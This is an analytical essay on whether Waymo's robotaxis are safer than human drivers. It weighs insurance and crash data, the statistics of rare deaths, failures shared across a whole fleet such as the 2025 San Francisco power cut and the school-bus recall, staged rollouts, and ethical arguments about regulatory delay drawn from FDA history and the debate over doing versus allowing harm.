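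Insurance claims offer a check on safety that doesn't depend on police reports or on anyone's reading of a crash narrative. In *Written Testimony* to a Senate committee, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña (2026), described a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re of Waymo's first 25 million driverless miles. It estimated 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury than for human-driven cars. Because Waymo's cars are newer than most, the researchers also compared them with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and still found reductions of 86 and 90 per cent. Swiss Re has a commercial interest in judging risk correctly, but it did the study jointly with Waymo, so this wasn't an outside audit.

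Liability claims depend partly on who was at fault, which may be why bodily injury claims fell further than injury crashes did. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 reports of driverless Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 72 of them somebody else ran into the Waymo, 48 times from behind. Waymo's own breakdown fits this, since a careful car can avoid running a red light but can't do much about the driver behind it. Its injury crashes at junctions were 96 per cent below the human benchmark, but rear-end crashes were only 48 per cent below.

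One crash in that newsletter would not appear in Waymo's comparison. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo's safety figures leave out freeways and crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo. The second exclusion is fair, since police records also don't list human drivers who cause a crash without being hit. But people seldom park in a freeway lane, and this way of counting misses the harm a car can cause by doing so.

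### Why deaths are harder to count

Americans drive about 80 million miles for every road death. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reported a worse figure for Waymo, calculated in January 2026 by Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, or one per 63.5 million, though the company was not directly responsible for either.

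Two crashes are far too few to support the comparison. At the average driver's death rate, 127 million miles would lead to 1.6 deaths on average, and chance alone would produce two or more deaths 47 per cent of the time. Raifman agreed that Waymo had not driven enough miles to support clear conclusions.

The comparison also mixes a rate for all driving with a rate for individual vehicles. Waymo illustrates the problem with two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has had a crash in 100 miles. If one of the cars is a robotaxi, its company records one crash per 100 miles, and comparing that with the rate for all driving makes the robotaxi look twice as dangerous as the other car, although their records are the same. The national death rate is a rate for all driving, while Waymo counts every fatal crash involving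 one of its cars, including crashes with other vehicles. If the average fatal crash involved one and a half vehicles, an average car would be in one about every 53 million miles, and Waymo's rate of one per 63.5 million would be slightly better than average.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* contains the standard calculation of how much driving would be enough. If deaths strike independently at a steady rate, the probability of seeing none over a given distance is

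P(no deaths) = e^(−rate × miles)

They used the American rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A car no safer than that would have at most a 5 per cent chance of driving about 275 million miles without a death. A company whose cars drove that far without a death could therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are very close to the 275 million required, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths, and each death raises it.

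| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence of matching human drivers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Measuring the death rate itself takes much longer. To estimate it to within 20 per cent, researchers need about 96 deaths, which would take some 8.8 billion miles at human drivers' death rate. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that clear comparisons become possible at around two billion miles. Waymo had driven nearly 200 million miles by early February 2026 and was adding about 14 million a month up to June. At that pace it would reach Koopman's figure in about ten years, though the fleet is growing.

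Waymo doesn't publish deaths separately, because it too thinks the mileage is insufficient. Its figures imply about three crashes up to June 2026 that killed or seriously injured somebody. If these include the two fatal crashes that Zipper reported, there were two or three fatal crashes in total, not counting any for which the company could not get a police report. At the average driver's rate, the expected number of deaths over 271 million miles is 3.4, and there would be two or fewer about a third of the time. For a driver 80 per cent safer than average, the expected number is 0.7, and there would be two or more about 15 per cent of the time. The evidence therefore rules out neither possibility, though counting vehicles instead of deaths modestly favours the safer driver.

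A single event can still change how safe a system appears. In August 2026 a man died in Dallas after a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's figures don't include his death because they run only through June and don't yet cover Dallas.

The serious-injury figures are much firmer. Waymo had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58, and even allowing generously for chance, the reduction is at least 85 per cent. Deaths may or may not have fallen by a similar amount. In ordinary traffic serious injuries far outnumber deaths, whereas two of Waymo's three serious crashes were apparently fatal. Perhaps its cars avoid nearly every serious crash they can, which leaves a few violent ones that other drivers cause. Or perhaps some serious injuries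 are missing because the company never obtained the police report. Three crashes are too few to tell whether either explanation is right.

Waymo has also used simulation, reconstructing fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and putting its software in the place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results are a reason for optimism about preventing the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers cause, but reconstructing those crashes can't reveal the mistakes that only software would make.

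### The researchers' objections

Several academics Zipper interviewed were unconvinced in January 2026 that robotaxis crash less than human drivers. Raifman was concerned about deaths. The others questioned whether the comparisons were fair, and the insurance institute's study addressed some of their points six months later.

Henry Liu, who runs the University of Michigan's centre for transport technology, said that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and that Waymo controlled what it released. Waymo replied that it publishes datasets of crashes and locations. The institute's study largely answers Liu's complaint, because outsiders read the crash reports and decided which crashes counted. But it still depends on the companies, which write the reports, and on Waymo, which supplies the mileage. Waymo's safety page also quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading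 of research partners, so the two are on friendly terms. David Harkey, the institute's president, concluded that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers". He added that the current data collection system could not monitor a large expansion.

Liu also objected that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 miles an hour or less, while people also drive on highways. Waymo's benchmarks exclude freeways, which removes much of the unfairness. The institute compared drivers in the same cities. If its figures for human drivers included freeway miles, the comparison may be biased against Waymo, because freeways have no junctions and few crashes per mile. These comparisons don't measure how the cars would perform on fast roads.

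Koopman pointed out that robotaxis often carry nobody. An ordinary taxi always carries its driver, and a passenger about half the time, so it averages 1.5 occupants. A robotaxi that runs empty half the time averages 0.5, so he would expect it to do a third as much harm to its occupants even if it drove no better. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, inside or outside its car, and that airbags deploy whether or not the seats are occupied. The reductions in airbag deployments and injuries are both 82 per cent. The institute's figures also support Waymo's answer, because empty cars can still collide, and collisions of all reportable kinds fell by 68 per cent. Koopman's point probably explains part of the gap between that and the 81 per cent reduction in injuries. It also applies to deaths, but nobody has enough data to correct for it there.

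Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's autonomy centre, asked how much Waymo's record depends on human help. The company's cars can contact remote staff in confusing situations. Zipper describes such workers across the industry as backup drivers who occasionally take the controls, while Waymo says its agents give the car additional information. An outside auditor, the German firm TÜV SÜD, found that Waymo's remote assistance programme followed the industry's best practices.

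The crash rates in the institute's study are for cars and remote helpers working together, which is a fair measure of the service that passengers use. But the study doesn't show what would happen if Waymo had many more cars for each helper, or if a power cut made hundreds of cars ask for help at once, as may have happened in San Francisco in December 2025.

Koopman and Liu doubted that miles driven by old software should count towards the safety of new software, and Koopman proposed that companies "reset the odometer" after a major update. Waymo says that splitting the record would make each piece harder to interpret, and that recent miles make up most of the total anyway. Cummings suggested that a bad update might have caused Waymo's cars to repeatedly drive past stopped school buses, which led to a recall in December 2025. Waymo declined to address that possibility directly. Peña told the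 Senate committee that no update goes out until three layers of reviewers have approved it.

If a software update means that Waymo's safety record has to start over, the time needed to detect a problem depends on the kind of crash. Over 14 million miles a month, human drivers would have about 53 injury crashes and Waymo, at its usual rate, about nine. If an update made the cars drive like average people, the company would know within weeks. But human drivers covering that distance would have only about one death every six months. A fault that killed somebody in one rare situation could therefore go undetected in the crash statistics for a long time, and Waymo would have to find it by testing.

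The institute's study can't show how software updates affected safety, because it pools the versions that Waymo ran from 2021 to 2024. It covers 50 million miles, less than a fifth of what Waymo had driven by June 2026. For newer versions, the public has only Waymo's own comparison, with no independent check.

### One system, one version, one operating domain

Waymo's figures cover only its own cars, but they are often used to support driverless cars in general. Waymo's cars are at Level 4 on an automation scale from 0 to 5, so they do all the driving without supervision within their operating domain. Driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot need a person watching the road, and IIHS warns that they carry risks of their own, because supervising a machine is monotonous and people come to trust it too much. Among fully driverless services, the institute's spokesman told Zipper that Tesla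 and Zoox had released too little data for any conclusion. A council that licenses all robotaxis because of Waymo's record is assuming that Waymo's competitors are as safe, and Cruise's 50 crashes are a reason for caution.

The system keeps changing. In July 2026, Waymo was adapting the sixth generation of its driving system to a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board. Much of what the earlier versions learned presumably carries over, and the company has a strong incentive to make sure it does. But the safety record comes from earlier combinations of software and car, and the more a new version differs from them, the weaker that record is as evidence of its safety.

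Experience so far suggests that the results carry over between similar places. The institute found no advantage in Austin based on few early miles, but by June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles there with 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. Atlanta, with under nine million miles, shows an 87 per cent reduction. These are all warm cities, however, and the figures cover only their surface streets. In August 2026 Waymo was about to begin driverless testing on freeways in Dallas, after having trouble on freeways elsewhere that year. It was also preparing to run without a human driver in Denver. None of the five cities in its data gets much snow, so neither the crash record nor the human benchmarks cover winters like Denver's. Keeping safety drivers in the Denver cars for one winter would delay a small fleet by a few months, and it would provide evidence of how the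 cars handle ice, which is missing from the 271 million miles driven in other cities.

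## Failures shared by many copies of one system

Ice also shows why a low average death rate can't settle the balance premise. On the first frozen morning of a Denver winter, some people brake too late, some crawl and some stay at home. A thousand robotaxis running one program would all make the same judgment about the ice. If that judgment is wrong, they fail together, and years of good driving in Phoenix would not have revealed the error.

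Between September 2025 and November 2026, Waymo had three failures shared by many of its cars. No one is known to have been hurt in them. They barely show up in the company's good crash record, which leaves out freeways, blocked ambulances and near misses.

### Three failures in Waymo's fleet

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut the power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm before they cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that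 just over 800 cars had entered the area, which makes an average of about two such stoppages per car.

An invented example shows how a queue can do this. Suppose each of 800 cars needs help once every five hours on a normal day, and each request takes a worker two minutes. Six workers can keep up. In a power cut, each car asks for help every ten minutes, which would take 160 workers. If only 20 are on duty, most of the fleet soon stops. With 80 cars, the same 20 workers would have coped. Waymo says its confirmation procedure dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller power cuts.

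The city's transport authority, SFCTA, reported that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled Waymos delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one that caused the power cut. The authority listed no injuries, but it did not say what happened to the patient who needed the ambulance. Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026 and declined to say how many remote workers it has per car.

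The school-bus failure began with a bad software update, as Missy Cummings had suspected. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. As a result, the software classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as obstructing it, and they drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo explained this in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

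All 3,067 Waymo driverless cars carried the fault, which could make them pass stopped school buses. The first known case was on 22 September, and Waymo sent out a correction between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions. The Austin school district counted at least 19 cases of Waymos passing its stopped buses, and Good Morning America reported no injuries in them.

Waymo opened freeways, the newest part of its operating domain, to some riders in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reported that Pierre Kreitmann, one of Waymo's engineering directors, said collisions there would be more severe and that roadworks and police activity could differ from those on city streets. In April 2026 six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. On 18 May seven more drove between cones into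 closed lanes in the Bay Area. Waymo then restricted freeway driving and recalled 3,871 cars. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the roadworks or had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The cars began to return to freeways on 25 June with new software.

Between 1 October and 9 November, 11 more Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). The last three did so three days after Waymo changed its operations to avoid closures. Another car, on Interstate 280, tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. A spokesman called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends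 all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

The order has no end date. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV will review it once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to roadworks and emergency vehicles. On 20 November Waymo was still working on a remedy. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) put the recall at 4,488 cars on 30 November. By then the DMV had given no sign of lifting the order.

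Waymo says that the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries. The spring and autumn cases involved 24 cars in total. Even if each had been an independent test, 24 harmless entries would be compatible with a 12 per cent chance of injuring somebody per entry. The cars often went in groups, so the tests weren't independent and the evidence that such entries are harmless is weaker still.

### Adding a rare fault to the example

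Suppose that in the invented example, where the system saves 80 lives a year, there is also a 1 per cent chance each year of a fault that strikes the whole fleet and kills 10,000 people. The expected loss is:

0.01 × 10,000 deaths = 100 deaths a year

Deployment now causes a net loss of 20 lives a year on average, although it saves 80 in 99 years out of 100. The chance of seeing no such fault in five years is 0.99⁵, or about 95 per cent, so five years of crash data would usually look the same whether or not the danger existed.

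A longer record helps very little. If the yearly chance of the fault appearing were 1 per cent, it would take 69 years before the fault was more likely than not to have appeared. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the chance was below 1 per cent would take about 300 years without the fault appearing. In this example the system breaks even at 0.8 per cent, so whether to deploy it could depend on the difference between 0.7 and 0.9 per cent, which is too small to detect from any crash record.

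### How much weight an invented catastrophe can bear

A defender of the cost-of-delay argument can object that the 1 per cent figure is arbitrary. At 0.01 per cent, the expected loss is one death a year and the system is plainly worth having. Anyone can argue against any technology by imagining a large enough disaster, and could as easily imagine a disaster in which a driverless fleet rescued thousands of people.

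The objection is right about numbers given without a mechanism. A critic who relies on shared failure should say what would go wrong, how many cars it would affect and how long it would last before somebody stopped it. Those details limit how many people could die. Waymo's 4,488 cars would have to kill more than two people each, on average, to cause 10,000 deaths. If driverless cars did a tenth of all American driving, at 50,000 miles a year each, there would be about 6.6 million of them, and one fatal crash for every 660 cars would cause that many deaths.

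How quickly a failure does harm also matters. If a bad update made the example's fleet ten times as deadly, it would kill about four people a week, and the operator would probably ground it within a few weeks. A failure could kill thousands only if it affected most of the cars within hours, for example if an attacker took control of them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block roads in an earthquake, flood or fire. A mild version of this has already happened in San Francisco, so it deserves more weight than an attack that nobody has carried out.

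Human drivers also share causes of failure, such as drink, ice and badly designed junctions, and power cuts confuse people as well as software. Waymo attributed the gridlock in San Francisco mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals. But drunk driving and icy roads are common enough that the example's 1,000 deaths already include those they cause. After a century of human driving, we know most of the ways people fail together, whereas newly released software has no such history.

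Another reply is that an operator can correct a whole fleet at once, which nobody can do with human drivers. Waymo did update 3,067 cars in 12 days, but quick updates don't always work. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the school-bus remedy had worked, because most of the incidents had followed it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo answered that it had received no citations since March. June's freeway software didn't keep cars out of closed lanes in October. August's bad release had reached the fleet through the same kind of update as the remedies.

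### Caps, rival suppliers and drills

A cap on fleet size limits the worst case, but it also limits the benefit. If half the fleet saves 40 lives a year and a shared fault kills 5,000, the expected loss is 50 lives a year, so deployment still loses more lives than it saves. A cap improves the balance only when harm grows faster than the fleet. Suppose half the fleet would do a quarter of the damage, because the remote workers could keep up and fewer roads would be blocked. The expected loss falls to 25, and deployment now saves 15 lives a year. Phil Koopman made the same point about scale after the power cut, in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*: "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem."

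Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Hector Castellanos, an Uber and Lyft driver, wants California to limit self-driving cars to 5 per cent of the state's rideshare vehicles. His union's campaign is largely about jobs. A cap meant to prevent shared failures would instead depend on how many cars a city and an operator could handle in an emergency, and would rise as they became able to handle more.

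Splitting the fleet equally between two companies with independent faults roughly doubles the chance of a disaster and halves its size, so the expected loss stays at 100. The second company may also be less safe. If its cars are only 50 per cent safer than people, the two fleets together save 65 lives a year instead of 80. Both fleets may also rely on the same phone networks, so one power cut could stop them both. The main advantage of having two companies is that a regulator can ground one fleet while the other keeps running. California has little of that protection. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) describes Waymo as the "virtually undisputed leader" among robotaxi companies.

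Operators can test for rare conditions before they occur. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that he and Matt Wansley had called for emergency plans covering lost communications and overwhelmed remote workers. He suspects that companies handle queues of requests badly and points out that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, someone has to decide which car moves first, and that is difficult if the software treats each car as independent.

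California now has rules that a drill could test. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can tell a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. San Francisco had complained that one response took almost an hour. A drill should include stalled cars that have lost contact with the company, because they can't receive the instruction.

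### How a staged rollout differs from a ban

In a staged rollout, a company starts with a small fleet or a limited operating domain and expands as evidence comes in. Suppose the example's fleet runs at a tenth of its planned size in the first year, half in the second and full size in the third. It would save 8, 40 and 80 lives, or 128 in all, which is 112 fewer than the 240 that immediate deployment would have saved. A three-year ban would save none of the 240, and without testing in the meantime, officials would learn almost nothing.

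The first stage probably won't reveal the disaster, since a fault with a 1 per cent chance of appearing each year has a 99 per cent chance of staying hidden in the first. But it can reveal smaller failures with the same cause. If a car enters an empty closed lane, engineers can study the mistake without waiting for it to kill a road worker. Waymo's limited freeway service had produced 13 such warnings by May 2026.

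Companies can also stage software updates. Delay usually does much less harm here, because cars waiting for the new version keep running the old one. But a small trial can easily miss rare mistakes. Suppose a new version makes a dangerous error once in a million miles, and Waymo's fleet drives 14 million miles a month. A month's trial in 1 per cent of the cars would have only a 13 per cent chance of catching the error, while a trial in 10 per cent of them would have about a 75 per cent chance. Waymo's faulty release of August 2025 reached most of its fleet in mid-September, before the first known school-bus case.

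California's order of November 2026 moves Waymo back a stage. Waymo's cars still carry passengers on city streets, and the company still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Nobody has published evidence that its freeway rides save lives, so any deaths caused by this delay can't yet be estimated.

Waymo was presumably satisfied with the June software before the cars returned, so the DMV needs a harder test this time. If the cars met about 300 freeway closures under supervision and never tried to enter one, the DMV could be 95 per cent confident that they would try to enter fewer than one closure in 100. The arithmetic is the same as for the 300 years without a disaster, but road crews close freeway lanes somewhere in California on most nights, so Waymo could finish the test in months.

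## Whether withholding a safer system makes one responsible for deaths

Suppose California keeps Waymo off its freeways for a year, and later data show that the cars would have prevented two deaths there. Those data could establish that more people died because of the DMV's order. To show that the order was wrong because of those deaths, a critic would also have to show that the officials should have foreseen them and that nothing else justified the order. To say that the officials killed two people, she would have to explain why they, and not just the drivers who crashed, killed them.

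People who make the cost-of-delay argument often fail to separate these claims. Second Thoughts' *Human Drivers Will Kill 11 People While You Read This* begins with a count that is about right, since 1.19 million road deaths a year worldwide is eleven in roughly five minutes. It ends by claiming that eleven Waymos could have saved those people. That is true only if somebody had known which eleven drivers to replace. Otherwise, saving them would have taken a worldwide fleet, and the writer concedes that Waymo is far from ready for one. He also holds that none of the difficulties "can excuse delay", which is a moral judgement that a count of deaths cannot settle.

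### The invisible graveyard

Critics of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that approves medicines in the United States, made this argument long before there were driverless taxis. The agency can err by approving a harmful drug or by holding back a good one. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* illustrates the difference between these mistakes with an imaginary boy called Tommy. If an approved drug makes him gravely ill, reporters film him in hospital and the officials take some of the blame, but if he dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents probably never hear of the drug. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), the economist Alex Tabarrok described such patients as buried in an "invisible graveyard".

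The physician Henry Miller, who led the FDA team that reviewed genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s, recalls that his team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. According to Pandolfi's *The Invisible Graveyard*, Alexander Schmidt, a former head of the agency, said he could not find a single case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, while hearings that criticised approvals were too frequent to count.

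Economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) is the best-known attempt to measure the cost of this caution. In 1962 Congress began to require proof that new drugs worked, in addition to proof that they were safe, and removed a 180-day limit on the FDA's decision. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 entirely new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

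To estimate how many new drugs would have appeared without the law, Peltzman fitted a model to the years 1948 to 1962, using the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. It predicted about 41 a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall in new drugs to the law. A comparison with Britain supports him. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only about half as many between 1966 and 1971, so a worldwide shortage of ideas does not fully explain the American fall.

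Peltzman concluded that patients lost much more from missing good drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, and that the net loss was like a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases. This measures what drugs were worth to the people who bought them, not how many people died, and he left the law's effects on drug safety to a longer study. The paper therefore doesn't prove that the FDA killed a certain number of people.

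Later evidence suggests that some of the delay had very little benefit. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* reports that the FDA approved more drugs after reforms in the 1990s, but the proportion that companies later had to withdraw did not rise. *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. The case for speed was about as strong as possible then, because the pandemic was killing thousands of people a day, and manufacturers still ran large trials first.

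Thalidomide is the usual example in favor of delay. The drug caused severe deformities in babies in Europe, and the FDA had not approved it when the harm came to light. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian research group, points out that the agency was still reviewing the drug and might well have approved it in the end. If so, American families escaped because the news from Europe arrived during the review. This is a modest argument for delay, since late adopters can learn from early ones, as Washington can from Phoenix, though somebody has to go first. Learning from other places also makes a mistaken refusal easier to spot. A city that bars robotaxis can track injuries in a city that allows them, whereas nobody can observe the patients an unapproved drug would have cured.

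The "invisible graveyard" of people who die waiting for approval explains why officials tend to delay too long, but it doesn't show that any particular delay was a mistake. Suppose a drug has an 80 per cent chance of saving 80 lives in its first year and a 20 per cent chance of killing 500 people. On average, approving it now would save 64 people and kill 100, so the regulator should spend the year testing it. Four times out of five, the tests will show that the drug was good, and critics will be able to correctly count 80 people who died waiting, but the regulator will still have made the right decision.

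### Doing harm and allowing it

Most people think it is worse to push a stranger into a river than to walk past one who is drowning. Philosophers call this the distinction between doing harm, which means starting the events that lead to it, and allowing harm, which means failing to interrupt them. By that standard, if a drunk driver kills someone on a trip that a robotaxi would otherwise have made, the driver does harm and the council that kept robotaxis out allows it.

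A ban is harder to describe as a failure to rescue. A council that declines to buy robotaxis resembles someone who walks past a drowning person, but one that forbids a company to run them resembles someone who holds back a lifeguard, whom we would blame much more. The FDA likewise stops willing patients from buying drugs that companies want to sell. The comparison is weaker if nobody knows whether the lifeguard can swim, because whoever runs the beach ought to check before letting him dive in. So the better the evidence that a system is safe, the more a ban resembles doing harm.

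In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005), the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued that the distinction between killing and letting die doesn't excuse governments. They assumed for the sake of argument that a leading study was right that each execution deters about 18 murders. A state that abolishes executions would then let about 18 innocent people die for each murderer it spares.

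The natural reply is that the state carries out executions but only fails to prevent murders. Sunstein and Vermeule answered that a government must have some set of laws about murder, with or without the death penalty, and that adopting either set is an act. They imagined an absolute monarch who has written all the laws on homicide and then, when her subjects kill one another, claims a private person's freedom not to get involved.

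Sunstein and Vermeule allowed that the distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it may make sense for individuals. If each of us had to prevent every harm we could, we would have little freedom left, and a person who injures a stranger usually has a worse character than one who fails to help. But they argued that officials can't complain that protecting people from domestic violence takes away their liberty, and that an official's character is a poor test of a policy. They also didn't think a lack of intention was much of an excuse. A regulator who rejects a car-safety rule doesn't intend the deaths that follow, but he has still chosen a policy that leads to them.

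On this view, a city council chooses between laws that permit robotaxis and laws that don't, so it can't defend a ban by saying that it left things as they were.

The law professor Carol Steiker replied to Sunstein and Vermeule in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required* (2005), published in the same issue of the Stanford Law Review as their paper. She accepted that governments have special duties but denied that this makes murders the state failed to deter morally equivalent to killings by the state. She also called the deterrence studies highly suspect. *Killing in Good Conscience* objects that the same reasoning would justify any injustice by the state that promised to save more lives than it took. *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State* extends the problem to criminal trials. Requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt frees some guilty people, who may go on to hurt others,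 so the rule looks hard to defend if the state is fully answerable for what they do. Sunstein and Vermeule had defended the rule by arguing that convicting an innocent person does much more harm than acquitting a guilty one.

The objection about state injustice applies only weakly to robotaxis, because an execution deliberately kills a chosen person and licensing a taxi service doesn't. Someone can therefore reject Sunstein and Vermeule's conclusion about the death penalty and still agree that a council is accountable for the deaths that follow a ban. Steiker's reply applies better, since a council may share the blame for a death without being morally equivalent to the drunk driver who caused it.

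Sunstein and Vermeule's view also makes it harder to single out one council for blame, since they applied it to pollution, highway safety and poverty relief too. If banning robotaxis is killing, so is leaving a dangerous junction as it is, and every government kills people with every budget. Officials who license robotaxis would also be killers, because the system in the invented example still kills 20 people a year. Sunstein and Vermeule wrote that rejecting the distinction "only begins the analysis", and gave the example of a large highway project, which will predictably kill some of its workers and may still be worth building.

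### A duty to stop driving

Philosophers who write about automated cars have mostly aimed their arguments at drivers. Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, hold that selling driverless cars is unethical until they are safer than human drivers. Once the cars are safer for other people on the road, Sparrow and Howard argue, the law should forbid human driving, because people may have a right to risk their own lives but have a much weaker right to risk the lives of others who haven't agreed to it. A person who insisted on driving would then be like a drunk driver today.

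Bhargava and Berkey (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, make the same comparison with drink-driving. They would ban the production and sale of new ordinary cars under certain conditions, for much the same reasons given for compulsory vaccination. Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, would keep human drivers out of regular traffic once automated cars are significantly safer, but propose a compromise for people who love driving.

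A driver's duty to switch to a safer automated car doesn't depend on the premise that withholding a safer system makes one responsible for deaths. Someone who drives puts other people at risk herself, so if she hits somebody she has done harm, not merely allowed it. It doesn't follow that a council that delays robotaxis has killed anyone. The duty also presupposes that she has a safer car to switch to, so it doesn't apply in a city that has none.

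Kranak (2020), in *Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?*, could not derive a right to drive from accepted rights such as freedom of movement, but found support for it in the consequences. The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one* calls for cities to allow robotaxis and leave safe drivers alone, partly because the fear of losing their own cars turns people against Waymo. A council can license robotaxis without deciding whether anyone has a duty to use them.

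### Who is saved and who is killed

In the invented example, people doing a tenth of the driving would have killed 100, and the system kills 20. Those 20 need not be among the 100, because crashes happen at different times and places when different cars are on the road. Perhaps only 5 of the 20 would have died under human driving. Then the system saves 95 people and kills 15 who would have lived, still a net saving of 80.

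The philosopher Patrick Lin made this point in 2013, in a passage quoted in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, 2014). He wrote that halving 32,000 road deaths might mean saving 20,000 people and killing 4,000 others. The same happens with injuries. The two people hurt in the pickup truck near the Golden Gate Bridge would probably have got home safely if no Waymo had stopped there.

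One can argue that only the totals matter, because each of the 95 people would lose as much by dying as each of the 15. A regulator who rejects the system to protect the 15 lets the 95 die, and if we had both lists of names, few of us would choose to save the people on the shorter one. Sparrow and Howard take roughly this view of public policy. They argue that any transport policy puts somebody at risk, and that waiting for a car that beats the best human driver would endanger many people to protect a few.

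The 15 people, or their families, can object that nobody may sacrifice them for the benefit of strangers. We don't let a surgeon kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin agree with the principle and argue that a liberal state may not violate one person's fundamental rights for the sake of others, however many there are.

But they deny that automated cars sacrifice anyone in this way, because they judge the decision by each person's risk when the government makes it. They imagine a man who flies from Egypt to South Africa because flying is safer than going by boat. His choice is sensible even if the plane crashes. If the risk of the example's 1,000 deaths is spread evenly over ten million people, the system cuts each person's yearly risk from 1 in 10,000 to 0.92 in 10,000. Beforehand, the 15 people it will kill have the same reason to want it as everyone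 else.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin attach the condition that the cars must not raise the risk for any identifiable group. Robotaxis that draw their passengers from buses can breach this condition, because they add traffic without removing any human drivers and so put pedestrians on those streets in more danger. Children crossing the road to a school bus may have been such a group in autumn 2025, when Waymo's faulty software was driving its cars past stopped school buses, even though the company's overall injury rate stayed low.

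Careful drivers are another possible group. Sparrow and Howard note that a small share of drivers cause most road deaths, so a car can be safer than the average driver and still more dangerous than most drivers. Suppose that of every 100 drivers, 10 reckless ones cause 64 deaths and the other 90 cause 36:

| Driver | Deaths caused per driver |
|---|---|
| Reckless human | 6.4 |
| Average human | 1.0 |
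| Car 10% safer than average | 0.9 |
| Careful human | 0.4 |
| Car 80% safer than average | 0.2 |

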